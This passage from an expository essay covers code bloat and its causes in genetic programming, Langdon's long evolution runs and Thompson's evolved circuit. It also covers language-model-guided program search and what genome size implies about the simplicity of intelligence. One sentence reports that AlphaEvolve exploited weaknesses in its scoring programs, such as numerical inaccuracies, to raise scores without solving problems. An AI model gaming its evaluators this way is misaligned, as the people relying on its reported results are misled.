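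Terence Soule and his colleagues tried to tell these causes apart. In *Removal Bias*, Soule and Foster (1998) used versions of crossover that discard harmful results. Protection helps much less when harmful changes are discarded anyway, so any growth that continues must have another cause. They found evidence for both protection and removal bias in at least two problems. In *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, Soule and Heckendorn (2002) added mutations that swap one instruction for another. These mutations can't change a program's length, yet programs grew more when the mutations were more frequent. The protection explanation predicts this, because longer programs benefit more when harmful changes are common. They also found that removing a larger branch had a worse effect on the score, while the relationship between size and effect was much weaker for added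 branches. They took this as support for removal bias and as evidence against the idea that populations drift towards long programs because there are more of them.

Stephen Dignum and Poli later proposed that bloat results from how crossover changes the distribution of program lengths. On average, crossover removes as much code as it adds, but repeated crossover produces many tiny programs. These are too short to solve the problem, so selection discards them and the average length rises. None of these explanations is generally accepted as complete, and several causes may act together. Selection on performance seems to be necessary for bloat, since Walter Tackett found in 1994 that programs did not bloat when parents were chosen without regard to fitness.

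Bloat resembles the surplus DNA of animals and plants, and Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, suggest that the two may have similar uses. But they differ in whether they protect against copying errors. A program usually undergoes one crossover whatever its length, so inactive code makes the crossover less likely to damage the active code. Surplus DNA doesn't protect the rest of the genome in this way, because copying errors occur at a certain rate per base.

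### Langdon's long runs

Most genetic programming experiments last about a hundred generations. Inspired by Lenski's experiment with bacteria, the computer scientist William Langdon let programs evolve for far longer in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017). Their task was to use two of six binary inputs to choose which of the other four to copy to the output. There are only 64 possible cases, so a program can get every one right. Each population had 500 programs, represented as trees, and new programs arose only by crossover.

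In a typical run, every program in the population was perfect by generation 312, but the program trees kept growing. One perfect program at generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, but only 111 of them affected its output. By generation 4,000 the largest tree had 328,723 instructions, while the working instructions of the whole population fitted within 721 positions near the root.

The inactive code protected the working code from crossover. A program can produce a constant 0 by ANDing an input with its opposite. If it then ANDs that 0 with a huge branch, the result is 0 whatever the branch contains. In the 500 generations after the population first became perfect, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parent only in code below a function whose output was constant, and nearly all of those were perfect too. The few failures mostly had smaller parents than average, in which crossover was more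 likely to hit working code. Selection removed these failures, which was enough to keep the average length rising over thousands of generations.

Langdon reasoned that this growth can't go on forever. If a program has *w* working instructions out of *l*, a crossover hits one of them with probability *w*/*l*. In a population of *N* programs, that happens about *Nw*/*l* times per generation, which is less than once when *l* exceeds *N* × *w*. So few programs then fail that selection no longer favours the larger ones, and length changes by chance. This is similar to the reasoning behind the drift barrier, because extra protection brings an advantage of at most *w*/*l*, and selection can't act on an advantage smaller than about 1/*N*.

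To test this, he evolved ten populations of 50 trees for 100,000 generations without a size limit. He expected lengths to level off at about 25,000 instructions. The median of the average sizes was fairly close, at 42,507, but the largest trees in each run reached between 3.6 million and 115 million instructions before sizes fell again. Programs therefore tend to return to the predicted limit after growing far beyond it. Only two of the ten populations solved the task, so the size of the working part was partly a guess.

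Numerical tasks allow improvement for much longer, because an approximation can always become a little closer. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved programs to approximate *x*⁶ − 2*x*⁴ + *x*² for up to a million generations. Populations of 4,000 typically improved more than a thousand times, by ever smaller amounts. In populations of 48, trees reached almost 400 million instructions, and in ten of the eleven runs they repeatedly grew and then collapsed in size. The eleventh run ended with over 90% of its trees at five instructions, a size that crossover can hardly change.

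*Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2022) describes programs that grew to more than two billion instructions, with expressions nested up to 20,000 deep. This depth slowed improvement because most operations lose some information about their inputs. AND, for instance, gives 0 for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the output doesn't show which of the three occurred. The effect of a change deep in a program has to pass through thousands of such operations and usually disappears before it reaches the output. This makes the program robust but also hides beneficial changes from selection.

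In linear genetic programming, a program is a list of instructions rather than a tree. The instructions read and write a few stored numbers. Langdon (2026), in *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, evolved such programs for 100,000 generations to predict a chaotic series of numbers. They grew to four million instructions, and Langdon typically still found hundreds of improvements late in a run. The long programs usually survived crossover and mutation unharmed. Almost all of their instructions moved information between the stored numbers without losing any, unlike the operations in the deep trees.

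Compression would remove some of this length. *Repeated Sequences in Linear Genetic Programming Genomes* reports large numbers of repeated stretches in programs that evolved by crossover, but not in those that evolved by mutation. A program made of repeats has a shorter description than its length suggests, as does a genome full of copies of one transposon.

### How small the working part is

Banzhaf and Bakurov tried to separate the working part of a program from the rest. They evolved program trees for 100 generations on five sets of real data, including house prices and the strength of concrete. For each tree, they recorded the output of every branch on the training cases, and where two branches gave the same outputs, they replaced the larger with the smaller. For example, they could replace a branch that computes *x* + *x* + *x* with one that computes 3*x*, even if the two were far apart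 in the tree.

The simplified programs were a half to a third as long as the originals and gave the same answers. The researchers then merged branches whose outputs were only similar, which made programs 10 to 20 times shorter but changed their answers. The average program in the population improved, probably because many were poor to start with, but the best ones became worse. In one case this merging left only a single input or constant, which was of little use. So the working part of a good program was considerably shorter than the whole program, but not tiny.

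The working part also grew over the generations, though much more slowly than the whole program, which suggests that the pressure Nordin and Banzhaf identified doesn't always keep it short. Even the exact version may be longer than necessary, because the method can only reuse branches that the tree already contains. It could not replace a twenty-instruction formula with an equivalent five-instruction one that was not already there. Langdon's perfect programs had a far smaller working share, less than one instruction in a hundred, but they had evolved for longer and on a task where constants are easy to make.

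### Penalising length

The simplest remedy for bloat is *parsimony pressure*, which subtracts a penalty for length from each program's score. A program with performance *f* and length *l* gets an adjusted score of *f* − *c* · *l*, where *c* sets the strength of the penalty.

The right value of *c* depends on how strongly length and performance go together. Suppose that each program's expected number of offspring is proportional to its adjusted score, and that crossover and mutation add as much code as they remove on average. The expected change in mean length from one generation to the next is then

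[Cov(*l*, *f*) − *c* · Var(*l*)] / (mean adjusted score).

Cov(*l*, *f*) is the covariance of length and performance, which is positive if longer programs tend to do better, and Var(*l*) is the variance of length. The change is zero if

*c* = Cov(*l*, *f*) / Var(*l*).

Take a population of four programs:

| Length | Performance | Adjusted score with *c* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 3 |
| 20 | 6 | 4 |
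| 30 | 7 | 4 |
| 40 | 7 | 3 |

The mean length is 25, the covariance is 12.5 and the variance is 125, so *c* is 0.1. Without a penalty, the expected mean length in the next generation is 27.1, and at that rate programs would more than double in length in ten generations. With the penalty, the expected mean stays at 25, and the longest program has fewer offspring than the 30-instruction program, which performs equally well.

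Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, derived this rule from an equation that the population geneticist George Price devised for biological traits. By recalculating *c* as the population evolved, they could hold the mean length steady, or make it rise in one phase of a run and fall in another. The rule controls growth but isn't designed to find the shortest program. If longer programs do worse, *c* becomes negative and the penalty becomes a reward for length.

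A living cell also faces a kind of parsimony pressure, since extra DNA takes energy to copy, but nobody adjusts its strength.

A penalty that is too strong rewards short programs that don't work. With *c* = 0.2, the adjusted scores in the example would be 2, 2, 1 and −1, so the worst performer would tie for first place. In another paper, from 1998, Soule and Foster report that parsimony pressure often lowers average performance because some populations fail, while others combine short programs with good results. A population that has shrunk to tiny programs has little material from which to evolve better ones.

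The penalty helps most when a longer program would fit chance patterns in the data. Nordin and Banzhaf give the example of a program that must turn 0, 1, 2 and 3 into 0, 1, 4 and 9. A list of four special cases and *x* · *x* both do this, but only the shorter program, *x* · *x*, also turns 5 into 25. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* (2011) describes a method that shortens programs when they begin to overfit and lets them grow otherwise. The method reduced overfitting on both datasets tested.

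A gentler approach uses length only to break ties, selecting the shorter of two equally good programs. This never sacrifices performance for brevity, but it needs a computer that can detect any difference in length. In a population of animals, genetic drift would overwhelm such a small preference.

### A circuit that nobody designed

An evolved mechanism can also have few parts and still be very hard to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, evolved a circuit to tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz one. He used a chip whose connections a computer can rewrite, and the computer tested each design on the actual chip. Thompson limited the circuit to a ten-by-ten corner of the chip, which 1,800 bits specified completely, and gave it no clock, the regular pulse that most digital circuits use to measure time.

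After about 5,000 generations the circuit worked almost perfectly, using fewer than 40 of its 100 cells. Some of those cells had no connection that could carry a signal to the output, yet the circuit worked worse when Thompson disabled them. It apparently relied on physical effects, such as interference between neighbouring parts, that chip designers normally try to suppress. It also worked less well in another corner of the same chip, or outside the temperature range in which it had evolved.

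This circuit is simpler than most engineers' solutions when measured by the number of parts. But its wiring diagram alone doesn't explain its behaviour, which also depends on the physics of one particular piece of silicon. The 1,800 digits are a short description only together with that chip, just as a genome is only together with a living cell.

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram argues that natural selection can optimise a feature only if it is quite simple. He says that even small programs can behave in ways that are very hard to predict, and that finding a program that produces a desired behaviour is harder still. He tried many step-by-step searches for programs with particular complex behaviours, and each time he went back to trying programs exhaustively or at random. He suspects that this limit on selection is largely why bodies consist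 of separate organs, each simple in some respects.

Thompson's circuit is evidence against the general claim, because selection improved a mechanism whose behaviour nobody could have predicted from its design. Selection needs only a supply of small changes, some of which raise the score, and doesn't have to work backwards from behaviour. Wolfram's failures fit cases where such changes are missing, as they were for the digital organisms that never evolved EQU without rewards for simpler operations. The deepest of Langdon and Banzhaf's trees also fit his view to some extent, since most changes to them had no visible effect. In these cases, selection is limited by how often a small change produces a small improvement, which varies widely among complicated mechanisms.

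### Searches guided by language models

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write the variations. Mutation and crossover change code blindly, but a language model trained on human programs can propose changes that look sensible. Google DeepMind's FunSearch was the first well-known system of this kind. Bernardino Romera-Paredes and colleagues described it in the *Nature* paper *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. People write the outline of a program and leave one important function open. The model is given earlier versions of that function and writes a new one. A separate program runs and scores the result, and good versions serve as examples in later rounds.

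FunSearch mildly favours short programs. It groups programs that have the same scores on all test inputs, and within a group it selects shorter ones more often as examples. A longer program with a better score still has the advantage, so the method resembles breaking ties by length.

The team's best-known result concerns *cap sets*, which are sets of points on a grid with three positions in each direction, chosen so that no three points lie on a line. The largest known cap set in eight dimensions had 496 points until FunSearch wrote a function that builds one with 512. The functions it evolved were typically only 10 to 20 lines long. While working on a related problem, the researchers read the code, noticed a symmetry they hadn't expected and used it to improve the search. The symmetry would have been much harder to see in a bare list of points.

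AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, can change whole files of up to several hundred lines. It has no fixed penalty for length. Users can have a language model grade each program for simplicity, then either add the grade to the program's score or discard programs that are too complicated. The length and readability of the results therefore depend largely on the task and on what the user asks for.

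AlphaEvolve found a rule, only a few lines long, for assigning jobs to computers in Google's data centres. The rule compares the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a job would use with the share of its free memory, and avoids leaving a machine with plenty of one and none of the other. Google reported that the rule recovers on average 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The engineers preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read and correct it. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two four-by-four grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method. It did this by making a long series of changes to a program that searches for such methods. The resulting method is a table of coefficients that a human reader can learn little from.

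In a 2025 study of 67 mathematical problems, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Wagner found that AlphaEvolve could sometimes turn solutions for a few particular sizes into a formula for every size, which is shorter than the list of solutions it replaces. But a search rewards anything that raises the score, even if it doesn't solve the problem, and AlphaEvolve also exploited weaknesses in the scoring programs, such as numerical inaccuracies, much as Thompson's circuit exploited its chip.

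Later systems have focused more on finding good programs in fewer attempts than on making them shorter. ShinkaEvolve, from the company Sakana AI, rejects new programs that are too similar to old ones, and *LoongFlow* (2025) adds stages in which the model plans a change and summarises the outcome. OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, by default groups programs partly by length and keeps good ones in each group, which preserves short programs without penalising long ones.

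The classic causes of bloat should matter less when a language model edits the programs. The model doesn't cut programs at random points, so inactive code offers little protection, and a model trained on human code tends to write functions of ordinary length. It can still add special cases and unnecessary checks if they don't lower the score. Papers on these systems mostly report scores, so it is hard to tell how often this happens.

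A program found by evolutionary search may need a lot of tidying afterwards, as the Lion optimiser did. An *optimiser* is the rule that adjusts the numbers in a neural network during training. Xiangning Chen and colleagues, mostly at Google, described the search for Lion in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). The search started from a standard optimiser called AdamW and used random mutations, without a language model. The program it found contained many redundant statements. After removing those, the researchers deleted steps that contributed nothing measurable, such as taking the arcsine of a number, and rounded the unusual constants.

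They also recognised a roundabout way of finding whether a number is positive or negative. The program squared the number, took the square root of the result and divided the original number by it. For −3 this gives −3/√9, or −1, and for any positive number it gives 1. A programmer can replace these three statements with a single *sign* function. The search did not favour the shorter version, because both train a network equally well. Lion, the simplified program, takes a few lines and stores one running average for each number in the network, where AdamW stores two.

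## What the size of the genome says about the simplicity of intelligence

The human genome is also the product of an evolutionary search, and it holds far too little information to list the connections in a human brain. Stored as a computer file, it would be slightly too large for a compact disc. Some people conclude from this that intelligence must have a short recipe. Whether they are right depends on whether "recipe" means the genome, the rule by which a brain learns, or the mind of an adult, which can have very different lengths.

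### How much information the genome holds

One copy of the human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four bases, so two binary digits (bits) can specify it. The whole sequence therefore takes 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. A person's second copy is so similar that it adds only about five megabytes.

Most of this DNA could change without affecting the organism. To find the part that matters, biologists compare species and look for stretches that have changed more slowly than they would under drift alone. Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014) used this method to reach the estimate in their title, *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*. A later comparison of humans with 239 other mammals raised the estimate to at least 11.6%, or 332 million bases, according to *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens* (Ponting, 2023).

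Comparisons between distant species can miss DNA that became important only recently. *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans* (Di, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses variation among living people, and estimates that mutations are harmful in about 7–9% of the DNA that doesn't encode proteins. Adding the protein-coding parts brings the total to roughly 60 to 75 megabytes. Grens's *Most of Human Genome Nonfunctional* describes a 2017 estimate, based on fertility rates, that at most 25% of the genome, or 194 megabytes, is functional.

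Even 75 megabytes is an overestimate, because a position holds two bits only if selection can keep the right base there. Di and colleagues count a mutation as harmful if it reduces fitness by more than one part in 100,000, and most of the harmful mutations they infer are weak. If every wrong base at some position reduced fitness by exactly one part in 100,000, a population with an effective size of 10,000 would have the right base there about a third of the time by Kimura's formula, compared with a quarter by chance, so the position would hold only about a fortieth of a bit.

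The total also depends on whether we describe a protein by its exact sequence or by what it does. Specifying a chain of 300 amino acids takes about 1,300 bits. Specifying a protein that binds ATP takes only about 37 bits, because one experiment found that about one in 10¹¹ random chains of 80 amino acids could do this. In *What is Thought?*, Baum extended the 37-bit figure to every human protein. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) corrected an arithmetic error in his calculation and got 1.7 million bits for a whole human being, or about 210 kilobytes. This is little more than a guess, because it relies on a single, fairly undemanding function. Elsewhere in the book, Baum puts the program in human DNA at about 80 million bits, or ten megabytes (quoted in *Book Review*, Palermo, 2020).

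The genome of the simple worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* could easily hold a list of the worm's neural connections. The worm has 302 neurons, so a table showing which of them connect takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold 200 million. The human genome is far too small to hold such a list for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, estimate that the list would take about 260 terabytes, which is about three and a half million times as much as 75 megabytes.

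The genome must therefore contain rules for making connections, and a short rule can cover any number of neurons. "Connect to your four nearest neighbours", for example, specifies a grid of any size. The argument from genome size establishes at least that either the wiring of a newborn's brain has a short description, given a cell and a body that can carry out the rules, or the genome leaves much of the wiring open.

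### The short time since the chimpanzee split

The human and chimpanzee lineages separated about six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. If human intelligence evolved mostly after that, the genetic changes behind it must fit into the difference between the two genomes.

Smith tried to measure that difference. A 2005 comparison had found 35 million single-letter differences and 5 million insertions or deletions. He assumed that 2% of these affect DNA that matters and that describing each takes ten bits, which gives one megabyte. About half of the changes happened on the human side, so the human share is half a megabyte. If 9% affected DNA that matters, the human share would be a little over two megabytes.

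Most of those changes probably have nothing to do with intelligence. If one base in a hundred million mutates per generation, drift alone should fix about 31 neutral changes each generation, or more than seven million since the split. Smith reached a much smaller figure, 6 or 81 kilobytes, depending on which molecules he counted. He estimated how many bits it takes to describe the network of chemical reactions in human cells, then took 2% of the total because human and chimpanzee DNA are about 98% alike. But a 2% difference in DNA doesn't imply a 2% difference in the network, since a single mutation can give a fly an extra pair of wings.

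A more basic problem is that the ancestor we share with chimpanzees could already see, remember, plan and learn. A small change can greatly improve a working program, but the size of the change doesn't limit how long the program is. The argument from the split therefore concerns only the step from ape to human intelligence, and most of the recipe for intelligence may be far older.

Baum thinks the difference between human and chimpanzee intelligence comes largely from better nurture. In his view, language allowed people to pass on useful mental programs, which accumulated over the generations. If he is right, the genetic change could be small because most of what separates a modern adult from a chimpanzee is not encoded in the genome.

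### Baum's argument, premise by premise

Baum's case in *What is Thought?* goes further than a limit on size. It has roughly these steps:

1. The world has a compact underlying structure.
2. A program that is short compared with the data it fits will usually be right about new cases of the same kind.
3. The human genome is very short compared with the experience that shaped it.
4. A program this short can work only if it reuses its code, in modules that correspond to real features of the world.
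5. The genome therefore captures the world's structure, and the mind that grows from it understands the world by exploiting that structure.

Learning theory supports the second premise with a simple proof. There are fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ programs of at most *n* bits. A program that is wrong in a fraction ε of cases has a probability of (1 − ε)^*m* of getting *m* independent cases right by luck. The probability that any such program passes all *m* tests is therefore less than

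2ⁿ⁺¹ · (1 − ε)^*m*.

This becomes tiny once *m* is well above 0.69*n*/ε. For a program of 80 million bits and an error rate of 1%, that threshold is about 5.5 billion cases. Baum estimates that evolution tested about 10³⁵ creatures on the way to humans, and Smith puts the number of organisms in the history of life at more than 10⁴². There seem to have been more than enough tests.

But most of those creatures had different genomes and lived in different conditions, so their lives did not test the human genome. The tests our ancestors did pass were of survival and reproduction. At best, the proof gives reason to expect the human genome to keep producing people who can survive and reproduce in similar conditions. It doesn't cover tasks our ancestors never faced, such as proving theorems.

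The fourth premise has no such proof. The formula depends only on the number of bits, not on how the program works. An 80-million-bit collection of unrelated tricks that had passed the same tests would be just as likely to pass the next one. Reusing code is one way to make a program short, but a program can also be short because it does less, or because something else, such as the error threshold, limits its length. The size of the functional genome is also a poor guide to intelligence. Ponting reports estimates of 239 to 367 million conserved bases for four other mammals, a range that includes the human figure.

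The first premise also doesn't guarantee that a short and useful program exists. Hsu (2009), in *Eric Baum*, notes that the basic laws of physics fit on a single sheet of paper but are of little use for designing a jet aircraft, because working out their consequences takes far too long. An animal needs a program that gives an answer in time. Smith gives the extreme example of a remarkably short program that meets his mathematical definition of universal intelligence but is useless in practice because it would take so long to do anything interesting. A short program that is intelligent in this formal sense is therefore easy to find, but it remains an open question whether one exists that also runs fast enough and needs no more experience than an animal can get.

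In a review of Baum's book, the cognitive scientist Aarre Laakso objected that compression isn't the same as understanding. WinZip compresses files, but nobody thinks it understands them, and Laakso asks why a better compressor would. Baum has a partial answer, since he requires a program to behave effectively in the world as well as be compact, and WinZip doesn't act on anything. But then effective behaviour accounts for much of the understanding, and a long program can behave effectively too.

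Baum also ran experiments, described in *Yes we think, but not like a machine does* (Hoare, 2004), in evolving programs to stack coloured blocks in a given order. When he evolved whole programs by mutation and mating, nothing intelligent appeared. He then evolved a population of about 1,000 small programs that bought and sold the right to make the next move, and only the one that finished the stack received a payment from outside. After a few hundred thousand training examples, the programs could solve problems with hundreds of blocks. This is a case of evolved code handling larger problems than those it began with. However, Baum had given the programs a function that counted the blocks already in place, and the results on Rubik's cube, where they had no comparable aid, were unimpressive.

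### Squeezing a network through a small genome

Shuvaev and colleagues, including Zador, tested the link between compactness and ability more directly. They used a small artificial neural network as the "genome" of a larger one. Each neuron in the larger network has a label, which was ten binary digits long for the simplest task. The small network receives the labels of two neurons and calculates how strong the connection between them should be. It does this for every pair, and so specifies the whole larger network.

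The researchers trained the large network briefly on a task, then adjusted the small network to reproduce the large network's connections as closely as it could. They rebuilt the large network from this imperfect copy and repeated the process, 500 times for the simplest task. Then they tested how well a newly built large network performed with no training of its own, which corresponds to an animal's innate ability.

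| Task | Numbers in the large network | Compression | Accuracy when newly built | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Recognising objects in small photographs | 1.4 million | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would score 10% on either task. When the team shuffled the connections the small network had produced for the digits task, performance fell to chance, so the exact pattern mattered. In a video game, a newly built network played almost perfectly even at about 3,500-fold compression.

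Compressing a network in this way sometimes made it more adaptable. In one task, a simulated cheetah had to run as fast as possible. Networks trained in the ordinary way often learned to tumble on their heads or slide on their backs. The compressed networks learned only normal running, and they adapted much faster when gravity increased by 50%. A network built to recognise photographs also learned to read house numbers as quickly when it started from the compressed version of its connections as when it started from a full copy.

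Other results went against the idea. A compressed network for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random connections. In the photograph task, compression made a network perform better at the start but didn't make it learn any faster from there. These results fit the second step of Baum's argument better than the fourth, because compression can remove features that work only in one setting but doesn't ensure that the rest are useful elsewhere.

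If all the cortex's wiring were innate, it would need about a thousand times more compression than the highest compression tested on the video game. That gap may matter less than it seems, because doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each label, so the smallest possible "genome" grows very slowly as the network gets larger. The paper also acknowledges that its method isn't natural selection. The method passes to the next "genome" what the large network learned, whereas animals don't write what they learn into their DNA.

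*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) later extended the method to networks with internal feedback and again found much more compressible solutions that performed equally well. Unexpectedly, after ordinary training, the connections within each module were less compressible for the easier of two tasks than for the harder one. A trained network can therefore be complicated even when its task is easy, and its size may greatly overstate how much information the task requires.

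### What the cell and the body supply

A genome does nothing without a cell to express its genes. *The Multi-Causal Basis of Developmental Potential Construction* argues that "encoding" is a metaphor when applied to an organism's form. A gene reliably leads to a particular protein only in normal conditions, and factors outside the genome can change how an organism develops without changing its DNA. The 75 megabytes leave out any information that the egg, the womb and the surroundings supply.

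The starting concentrations of chemicals in the fertilised egg may add little information. Smith allowed five bits for each important chemical, which comes to about 20 or 260 kilobytes, depending again on which molecules count. This leaves out how the egg's contents are arranged and what the mother contributes during pregnancy. But the mother's genome specified much of this, so counting it all as extra information would count some of it twice.

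Chemistry is probably a larger omission. The genome doesn't contain rules for how a protein folds or how a growing nerve fibre responds to a chemical signal, because in a living cell physics determines how these processes unfold. Someone who wanted to run the genome's recipe on a computer would have to supply rules for all this chemistry, in a form that runs fast enough, and those rules might take much more than 75 megabytes.

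On the other hand, an engineer wouldn't need most of what the genome specifies. The 75 megabytes also include instructions for building a liver and an immune system, and for keeping every cell alive. Some of the instructions for the brain may be as unnecessary as the extra subunits in a trypanosome's ribosome. A recipe for intelligence written in another language could therefore be shorter than the genome. It could also be longer, because the genome's size is an upper limit only for someone who already has a human cell and somewhere for it to grow.

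### The learning procedure and the learned system

A short *learning procedure*, the rule that changes a brain with experience, can produce an enormous *learned system*, the brain that results. For example, a program of a few lines can read a library and count how often each word follows each of the others. The table it produces may have millions of entries. Most of the information in the table came from the books, so the shortness of the program doesn't make the table simple.

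The human brain receives much more information than it inherits. Smith estimates that the eyes send it about three million bits per second, or 75 megabytes in less than four minutes. Over a lifetime, the total is about 4 × 10¹⁵ bits, though much of it is repetitive and the brain keeps little of it. His estimates of how much a person can remember range from 10 billion to 10 trillion bits. Even the lowest is about 17 times what the functional genome holds, although he considers the research behind these figures very poor.

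This is a problem for Baum's comparison of the genome to source code and the brain to the program that runs. Everything in a compiled program comes from its source code or the compiler, but much of what an adult brain contains comes from elsewhere. Laakso quotes Baum as claiming that even mathematicians' new axioms "must have been inherent in the DNA program". Genes may well limit which axioms people can think of, but it doesn't follow that the genome contains those axioms.

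The genome's 75 megabytes have to cover both the learning procedure and whatever the brain can do without learning, and nobody knows how much goes to each. Zador thinks animals rely mainly on innate structure. If so, much of the brain's share may specify particular abilities, and the learning procedure might take up very little. If innate abilities are few, the procedure could be longer and more elaborate within the same total.

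The 75-megabyte total doesn't show that the contents are elegant, either. It would be enough for 7,500 separate mechanisms with ten kilobytes of instructions each. A clumsy device can also have a short description, as the Apollo 13 air filter did. A complete recipe for intelligence that fitted into 100 kilobytes would leave much less room for thousands of special cases. Smith's lower estimates would imply something like this if they covered the whole recipe, but at most they cover the difference between humans and other animals.

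### One general procedure or many specialised parts

Genome size can't settle whether the brain relies on one learning procedure or on many specialised mechanisms, so researchers look at the brain itself. In 1978 the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that every part of the cortex performs the same basic operation. On this view, the visual cortex handles vision mainly because it receives signals from the eyes. He pointed out that similar layers and columns of cells repeat throughout the cortex. Shuvaev and colleagues note that such repetition saves space in the genome, because one set of instructions can produce many copies of a circuit.

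*Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* (2015) cites a 1988 experiment in support of this idea. Mriganka Sur and colleagues redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the auditory cortex, the part of the brain that normally processes sound. Neurons there began to respond to visual patterns, much as neurons in the visual cortex do. Sur's group later reported that ferrets rewired this way reacted to light arriving by the new route as if they saw it. But the new visual map was less orderly than a normal one, which suggests that the two areas aren't fully interchangeable. In people born blind, the visual cortex often responds to touch when they read braille.

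In 2023 the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer reviewed well-known examples of the brain apparently reorganising itself after injury or sensory loss, and argued that regions don't take on completely new functions. In their view, learning strengthens abilities that a region already had in a weak form. For example, the visual cortex of a sighted person may already receive some information about touch. If they are right, the flexibility of the cortex is weaker evidence for a single general procedure than it first seems.

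In *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?*, the blogger DragonGod takes the specialised view, arguing that human intelligence is an ensemble of many narrow problem-solvers. The main example is face recognition. Damage to one brain region can leave a person unable to tell faces apart while still recognising other objects, and a few people have the opposite problem. Recognition also becomes narrower with age. Six-month-old babies can distinguish monkey faces about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. DragonGod argues that a truly general mechanism for recognising faces wouldn't narrow like this.

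The narrowing is poor evidence against a general learning procedure, because a general learner with limited capacity would also get better at what it sees often. DragonGod allows that a general intelligence might create narrow problem-solvers as it needs them. The adult brain would then be an ensemble built by a simple procedure. A reader commenting on *Is general intelligence simple?* adds that general and modular intelligence lie on a spectrum, and that humans clearly have some of both. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, also combines the two, describing general intelligence as a system of interdependent specialised processes.

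Experiments on face recognition support both sides. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual face-selective regions, so experience seems necessary. But in 2020 Apurva Ratan Murty, Nancy Kanwisher and colleagues found that people blind from birth respond selectively to faces they touch, in roughly the region where sighted people respond to faces they see. Something other than visual experience must influence where the region forms. It could be an inherited mechanism specific to faces, or just an inherited pattern of long-range connections that makes the region suitable.

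Language is similarly disputed. In passages that Palermo quotes, Baum points out that adults can learn a new sport or profession but can't pick up a language as effortlessly as a child does. Groups of children can also turn their parents' makeshift language into a full one. He takes this as evidence that people have a special-purpose ability to learn language, and says that most linguists agree. Laakso replies that there is no such consensus, since many linguists think children learn language with more general abilities. A general learning procedure could also produce an age limit if it became less flexible over time, although it would then be harder to explain why other skills suffer less.

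*The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* treats the dispute as being about how much specialised knowledge the genome supplies and how much the brain acquires. The answer may differ between parts of the brain. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists abilities that animals have with little or no learning, such as mice reacting to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Older structures below the cortex are important in many such behaviours. In 2023 Kimberly Siletti and colleagues sorted more than three million cell nuclei from across the human brain by which genes were active in them. They found more than 3,000 groups, with especially high diversity in the older midbrain and hindbrain. If diverse cells mean diverse mechanisms, many of the genome's instructions may be for these older parts and relatively few for the cortex.

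This would also be compatible with Marcus's view. He considers memory one of the human mind's main faults because it retrieves things by association with the present situation, while a computer can retrieve an item directly from its address. As a result, people forget what they know and remember what they don't need. But retrieval by association also lets an animal use a memory without knowing in advance where to look, so it may be a reasonable design with some bad side effects. Even if Marcus is right that it is a clumsy inheritance, the cortex could still learn by a fairly simple rule, and the clumsiness could come from older systems that supply its goals and direct its attention.

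## What evolution implies for how to search for general intelligence

Natural selection has no goals, yet it produced human intelligence. Several writers have concluded that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do the same with much less effort. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared building intelligent machines to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people managed it.

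*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two forms of the argument that engineers can create general intelligence because evolution did. The first is that evolution produced intelligence without foresight, which suggests that the problem isn't extremely hard and that engineers will probably solve it by some method of their own. The second is that engineers could run an artificial version of natural selection on fast enough computers. Both assume that intelligence evolved without extraordinary luck.

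### The cost of repeating evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how fast the computers would have to be. They considered only the time since nervous systems appeared, because an engineer with electricity doesn't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They counted neurons rather than organisms, because testing a candidate for intelligence probably means simulating how its brain develops, learns and thinks. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time, and if each had a fruit fly's 100,000 neurons, they would have 10²⁴ in total. Other animals might bring the total to 10²⁵. To simulate that many neurons over a billion years of evolution within a year, a computer would need to perform between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending on how detailed the simulated neurons are. (Their figures for the simplest neurons seem to give 10³⁴ as the lower end.) The fastest supercomputer in 2012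 performed 10¹⁶. Computers were then becoming ten times as powerful every 6.7 years, a rate that would make them only about 10¹⁵ times as powerful after a century.

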